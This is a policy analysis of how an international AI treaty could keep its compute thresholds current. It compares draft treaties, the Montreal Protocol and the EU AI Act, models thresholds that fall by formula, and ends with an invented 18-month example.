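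If neither state knows who will lead, both have a reason to fix equal terms for longer. With even odds of leading at each renewal, A and B would each average 11.7 a year. They could agree on 11.7 each from the start and avoid both the swings in their benefits and the repeated bargaining. That would be easiest before either had a clear lead, which is a reason to settle the division of benefits early and leave later reviews to technical matters.

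A change in the lead would be more dangerous if the parties could not measure it. Companies keep their best models private for a time, and outside measurements of the frontier are imprecise. Suppose A and B both believe that they are ahead. Each expects 14.7 and C expects 6.7, for a total of about 36, but the treaty is worth only 30. Together they have to accept about 6 less than they expect, or the treaty lapses. An independent assessment before each renewal could correct these beliefs, but a government that gains from looking stronger than it is would have little reason to open its companies' models to the assessors.

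## Giving different decisions different timetables

A review that reopens a whole treaty gives every government something to bargain over. If the treaty fixes the division of benefits for many years but lets technical numbers change within weeks, a government gains less by blocking a change to a number, and the change does not have to wait for a political settlement.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer made both kinds of change at a meeting in London in June 1990. They sped up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covered, using a procedure called adjustment. An adjustment needs a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and it binds every party six months after the depositary circulates it. They also added new chemicals, which required an amendment and 20 ratifications. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, and the amendment took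 effect in August 1992, about 25 months after it. Governments had agreed to both changes in the same week, so the procedure accounted for much of the difference, although new chemicals probably also raised more difficulties at home than faster cuts did.

### Sorting the decisions

An AI treaty could use the same division, with more levels. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI staff wrote to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests sorting definitions by how much they matter and how quickly technology might overtake them. The definition of an AI chip may need frequent correction, but most corrections would hardly affect a government's interests. Voting rules matter a great deal but do not go out of date when models improve. A compute threshold is hard to classify because it goes out of date within months and determines which companies may train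 which models.

The table shows one way to arrange these decisions. It combines features of existing treaties and published drafts.

| Decision | Who decides | Vote | When it binds | How a state can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cut in a compute threshold | Director of the technical body | None | At once, for 90 days | Ask the council to cancel it |
| Thresholds, tests and chip definitions | Council of governments, on the technical body's proposal | Two-thirds, including the United States and China | After 30 days | Vote against it |
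| Which capabilities the treaty covers, and the formula for lowering thresholds | Yearly conference of all parties | Two-thirds, if consensus fails | After six months | File an objection; the decision fails if one-third do |
| Purposes, voting rules and basic duties | All parties | Consensus, then ratification | Two years or more | Refuse to adopt or ratify it |

The technical body takes measurements and proposes changes, but governments decide, except in an emergency. Giving the United States and China a veto in the council makes changes harder, but without one they would be unlikely to join. The Montreal Protocol now has a weaker version of this protection, which requires the two-thirds vote for an adjustment to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

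### What the draft treaties propose

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulating those above 10²¹. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, and a yearly review conference would discuss both thresholds. The articles on these meetings include no voting procedure for adopting a new threshold and no date on which it would become binding. Another article would let an international agency adjust the thresholds, but it only requires the parties to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. Until they did create it, the parties could conclude at a yearly meeting that the ban's threshold was too high and have no agreed way to lower it.

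The two versions of MIRI's treaty take opposite approaches to who decides. The web version creates an agency modelled on the OPCW, with a yearly conference of all parties, a technical secretariat and a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes, and the secretariat's proposals need a simple majority. If all 15 members vote, eight can lower a compute threshold against the wishes of both the United States and China. A quorum is ten members, so six votes would be enough if only ten attended.

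Scher and colleagues' later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, replaces that council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China. They act by consensus, and either can veto a change that the technical body makes. The new version has no yearly conference. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can respond faster if fewer parties have to approve each change. This is true when the two governments agree, but nobody else can break a deadlock between them.

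The two versions differ in the same way on amendments. Under *Article XIV* of the web version, any party may propose an amendment, a third of the parties must support considering it, and all must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. In the later version, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. Other parties can send recommendations, but the council may ignore them. The United States and China could therefore rewrite the basic duties of every other member as quickly as they could change a number.

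Both versions keep a review conference every three years and acknowledge that this interval may prove too long. It would do less harm than the NPT's five years, because the thresholds can be changed between conferences. In both versions, if inaction would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change a compute threshold, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it.

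The later version also contains a list of approved training techniques. Any training run above 10²² operations may use only methods on the list, so a newly discovered method is forbidden at that scale until the technical body adds it. Most rules for AI permit a new method until somebody restricts it, which leaves a gap after every breakthrough. The list closes that gap for declared training runs, but it also delays harmless improvements. It does not stop secret runs or methods so efficient that a dangerous model needs fewer than 10²² operations.

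The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues relies on decisions about individual models. It would set a compute threshold above which developers need close oversight, including audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. An institute that found a dangerous model above the threshold could act without waiting for governments to agree on a new threshold. Their survey also describes a framework by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that replaces numbers with descriptions, such as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. These descriptions do not go out of date, but someone still has to decide which models they fit.

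Aarne and Petrie propose enforcing some rules through the chips. A security processor on each chip would check that the chip's owner followed the current rules. To change the rules, every member of an agreed group of major states or blocs would have to sign a software update. Each update would expire, perhaps after three months at first or even one, and a chip without a new one would lock. The group would therefore have to agree several times a year on new rules, or at least on keeping the old ones.

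Countries cannot use software to settle which chips must carry the processor, because a country able to make its own chips could leave the processor out. Aarne and Petrie leave that question to continuous renegotiation, with no fixed interval or voting rule, so settling it would depend on countries being willing to agree, as it would at a review conference.

| Draft | Regular review | Who changes the main rule | Consent needed | Fastest change |
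|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | At least yearly | A future agency | Left open | Left open |
| MIRI, web version | Yearly conference; full review every three years | Secretariat and 15-member council | Council majority | At once, for 30 days |
| MIRI, later version | Every three years | Technical body | No veto by the United States or China | At once, for 30 days |
| Aarne and Petrie, rules on chips | Each time an update expires | Group of major states or blocs | All of them | When owners install the update |
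| Aarne and Petrie, choice of chips | Continuous | Governments | Some form of consensus | As agreed |

### AI rules already in force

The EU's AI Act, a law rather than a treaty, already has several review timetables. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to check once a year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

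The compute threshold has a faster procedure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can change that figure as algorithms and hardware improve. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by three more. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

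The EU changed the Act itself in 2026, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The change took just over eight months, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to entry into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). It took effect six days before many high-risk duties would have applied under the old text. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the package postponed high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months, added two bans and rolled back nothing already in force. The compute threshold had applied since August 2025, which implies that it stayed at 10²⁵.

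A fast procedure may still go unused, and the Commission does not appear to have used its own power to change the figure either. If efficiency has improved threefold a year, a capability that needed 10²⁵ operations when the Act took effect in August 2024 needed about 8 × 10²³ by November 2026. The Commission may have good reasons to wait, because a lower figure would cover many more companies and because the Commission can designate a dangerous model individually.

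American rules have not produced a change either. President Biden's 2023 executive order let the Secretary of Commerce revise a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised any revision. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have given a state agency a similar power, but the governor vetoed it. Under the law California passed in 2025, a state department is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to make them.

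Governments have changed computing thresholds for chips. In 2026, the EU extended its export-control list to less powerful data-centre chips. The United States revised its export rules in October 2023, a year after introducing them, because companies were designing chips that stayed just below the limits. Aarne and Petrie judge that the revision covered the relevant chips, and that buyers then turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. The chips designed around the old threshold were sold openly, so officials could see that it had failed. The failure of a training threshold would be harder to see, which may partly explain why nobody has changed one.

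The Council of Europe's AI convention sets out general principles on human rights and has no compute threshold to update, so it will seldom need quick amendment. Once it is in force, its parties will meet when necessary or when a majority asks, and can recommend how to interpret its principles. Amendments will be slow because they will bind only after every party has accepted them.

Other institutions review the evidence without changing any rule. The UN's 40-member scientific panel reports every year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss its findings. The International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. It also issued shorter updates in October and November 2025, after concluding that a year was too long to wait. These updates were easy to publish because no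 government had to accept a new duty. A treaty's technical body could publish on a similar schedule, leaving governments less time to claim they did not know a threshold was outdated.

### Thresholds that fall by formula

A treaty can also lower a threshold without a new decision. The Kigali Amendment works this way, setting out in advance a series of cuts in refrigerant gases that runs for decades. For training computation, the parties could write

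C(t) = C₀ / f^t

where C₀ is the first threshold, t is the number of years since it took effect and f is the yearly improvement in efficiency that the parties expect.

If the true improvement is g, the smallest training run that can produce a dangerous capability shrinks by a factor of g^t while the threshold shrinks by f^t. The safety margin M then lasts until

(g/f)^t = M, so t = log(M) / log(g/f)

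provided that g is larger than f. Only the error in the forecast uses up the margin. The table gives the result for a tenfold margin.

| True efficiency gain per year | Fixed threshold | Threshold falls 3-fold a year | Threshold falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | No limit | No limit, but twice as strict each year as intended |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 40 months | No limit |
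| 16-fold | 10 months | 17 months | 28 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months |

Suppose governments need 12 months to change the threshold formula. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the interval formula gives three months between reviews for a fixed threshold and 28 months for one that falls threefold a year. Even a threshold formula that assumes half the true rate of improvement is therefore much better than none.

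The schedule needs a stopping point. A ban that begins at 10²⁴ operations and falls threefold a year reaches 10²² after a little over four years. If MIRI's monitoring threshold fell at the same rate, from 10²² to 10²⁰, inspectors would have to monitor training runs that a single H100 chip could finish in just over a day at its full rated speed. The parties would need another way to control dangerous models well before then.

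They could tie f to a measured rate instead of fixing it, as some governments tie pensions to inflation. But researchers' estimates of efficiency gains differ widely, and developers who wanted a slower decline could keep their best methods secret. A fixed schedule with a yearly chance to change it is harder to manipulate. Neither approach helps with a sudden jump, since a breakthrough can use up the whole margin before the next scheduled cut.

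### Interim measures

When AI capability jumps, the parties need someone who can act first and seek approval afterwards. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, for example, the UN's drug commission can order states to control a new substance provisionally while experts study whether it is dangerous.

MIRI's 30-day emergency changes apply the same idea to AI, but 30 days is a short time for institutes to reproduce a new training method, work out how much computation it saves and brief their governments. A developer could also wait out the measure, since delaying a large project by a month is much less damaging than abandoning it. An interim measure should last at least as long as the procedure that confirms it. If a council needs two months to gather evidence and its decisions take effect a month after the vote, the measure has to last about three months.

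The drafts leave two other points open. Neither forbids the director from reissuing an emergency change when it lapses, which could make a temporary power permanent. The later draft lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions but does not make clear whether a veto could end an emergency change before the 30 days are over. If it could, a government whose company was about to use a dangerous method could cancel the change on its first day.

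### What continues if nobody agrees

The parties also have to choose which rule applies when a vote fails. If the last threshold stays in place, a state that benefits from a loophole gains by delaying the review. It gains much less from delay if the last schedule continues, because the threshold keeps falling while the parties argue, and a state that wants it higher has to persuade the others. The limits also stay in force after a failed vote, whereas under a sunset clause they would expire.

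The chip-based proposal has a harsher default. Chips would lock when an update expired, so a failed negotiation would stop AI work instead of lifting the limits on it. Countries whose companies depend on the most chips would be hurt most, and a state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the approving states extend the existing rules. With only three approvers, however, two could still withhold the extension and make demands of the third.

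Requiring fewer signatures creates a different danger. A state could sign a strict new update in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. The paper suggests making chips prove which rules they are running, or keeping each state's signing key in a device that cannot approve two conflicting updates. It also considers locking chips used for research while leaving those that run hospitals and other services on a basic set of rules. That would keep up the pressure to agree and do much less harm if the talks failed.

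Under the AI Act, the power to change rules continues by default. The Commission has the power to change the threshold for five years from August 2024, and that power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. Either can also revoke it at any time. An AI treaty could give its technical body power on the same terms, so that the parties kept control of it without having to vote to renew it.

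### Objections

Delegation can bind a state to a rule it voted against. Supporters reply that the state agreed to the procedure when it joined, as parties to the Montreal Protocol do. That answer works well for a narrow power, such as changing a number within stated limits, but poorly for the later MIRI version, under which two governments could change everyone else's basic duties. A state that objected could leave only after surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters. All the parties should therefore keep control of the treaty's purposes and voting rules, even though changing them takes years.

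National law can be an obstacle too. In a 2006 case about exemptions for a pesticide, a US appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were not law that American courts could enforce. An updated threshold may therefore bind a state internationally without binding its companies. A country can reduce this problem by passing a statute in advance that requires its regulator to apply the treaty's current threshold.

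The technical body could be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies or governments it is meant to supervise. This is a bigger worry for AI than for chemicals because a few companies hold much of the expertise on frontier models, and a change to a threshold or a list of approved techniques could be worth billions of dollars to one of them. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a group of states could write rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by a rival. A captured body might do nothing, or it might tighten the rules to protect companies that already have powerful models.

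Publishing the evidence and drawing staff from rival countries would make either kind of favouritism easier to detect. Separating jobs would help more, because a company would have to influence the national institutes that measure a model, the technical body that proposes a number and the governments that vote on it. An emergency power cannot have so many checks, so its safeguard is that it expires. The annotations to MIRI's web version describe leaders as reluctant to hand power to experts, and experts as doubtful that politicians will settle technical questions well. Both groups would need less trust in each other to accept a measure that expires.

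A wrong formula could also do damage automatically every month. If the parties expect sixfold improvement a year and get threefold, the threshold will be four times too low after two years and will stop some useful, harmless models. The parties can correct that by raising the threshold, but if it was too high, lowering it will come too late once someone has trained and copied a dangerous model. The formula should therefore lean towards the faster estimates, though not the most extreme one, because a limit that stops too much ordinary work would lose political support.

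### Eighteen months under a layered treaty

An invented example shows how the design in the first table might work. The treaty starts with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the smallest training run that can produce a dangerous capability. The threshold falls by a factor of three each year, in quarterly steps. In month 7, a new method immediately makes training ten times as efficient, and from then on efficiency improves sixfold a year. Both quantities below are in units of 10²⁴ operations. In reality, the parties could only estimate the last column.

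| Month | What happens | Threshold | Smallest dangerous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The treaty enters into force. | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | The technical body starts testing models trained below the threshold. | 10 | 91 |
| 2 | Its first results match the expected threefold rate. | 10 | 83 |
| 3 | The first scheduled cut takes effect without a vote. | 7.6 | 76 |
| 4 | The council exempts a medical model that inspectors have examined. | 7.6 | 69 |
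| 5 | One government proposes suspending the next cut but fails to win two-thirds. | 7.6 | 63 |
| 6 | The second scheduled cut takes effect. | 5.8 | 58 |
| 7 | Researchers announce a method that they believe is 20 times as efficient. Within a week the director cuts the threshold twentyfold for 90 days. | 0.29 | 5.3 |
| 8 | Institutes in three countries try to reproduce the result. Two companies postpone training runs. | 0.29 | 4.5 |
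| 9 | The institutes find a tenfold gain. The council votes for a tenfold cut instead. | 0.29 | 3.9 |
| 10 | The interim cut expires and the council's decision takes effect. | 0.44 | 3.4 |
| 11 | The technical body reports that efficiency is now improving faster. | 0.44 | 2.9 |
| 12 | A scheduled cut takes effect. The yearly conference votes to base later cuts on a sixfold rate. | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 13 | Governments consult their companies about the new formula. | 0.33 | 2.2 |
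| 14 | Four of the 30 parties object, too few to stop it. | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| 15 | Another cut takes effect at the old rate. | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 16 | The council replaces a saturated hacking test with a harder one. | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 17 | The new test takes effect. | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 18 | The last cut at the old rate and the new formula take effect. | 0.19 | 1.0 |

After the discovery, the threshold remains too high for less than a week. Under a fixed threshold with yearly reviews and a 12-month wait before changes take effect, the parties would first discuss the discovery in month 12 and bring a lower threshold into force in month 24, about 17 months after the danger arose.

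The yearly conference can work more slowly because the error it handles grows gradually. Between months 10 and 18, efficiency improves twice as fast as the formula assumes, but the threshold never rises above about a fifth of the smallest dangerous run. The director's overreaction in month 7 delays two companies and lasts until the institutes have better evidence.

The weakest point is the vote in month 9. If the United States or China refused to confirm the cut, the threshold would return to its scheduled level of 4.4 in month 10, above the smallest dangerous run of 3.4. Later scheduled cuts would not close the gap, because efficiency would be improving faster than the schedule lowered the threshold.

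The treaty could instead keep an interim cut in force until the council voted to cancel it. A government would then gain nothing by refusing to confirm the cut, but the director could impose a lasting limit with the support of either the United States or China alone, and neither is likely to accept that. A milder rule would phase out an unconfirmed cut by doubling the threshold each month until it reached the scheduled level. In this example, the threshold would stay below the smallest dangerous run through month 12, when the yearly conference meets and the two governments could try again.
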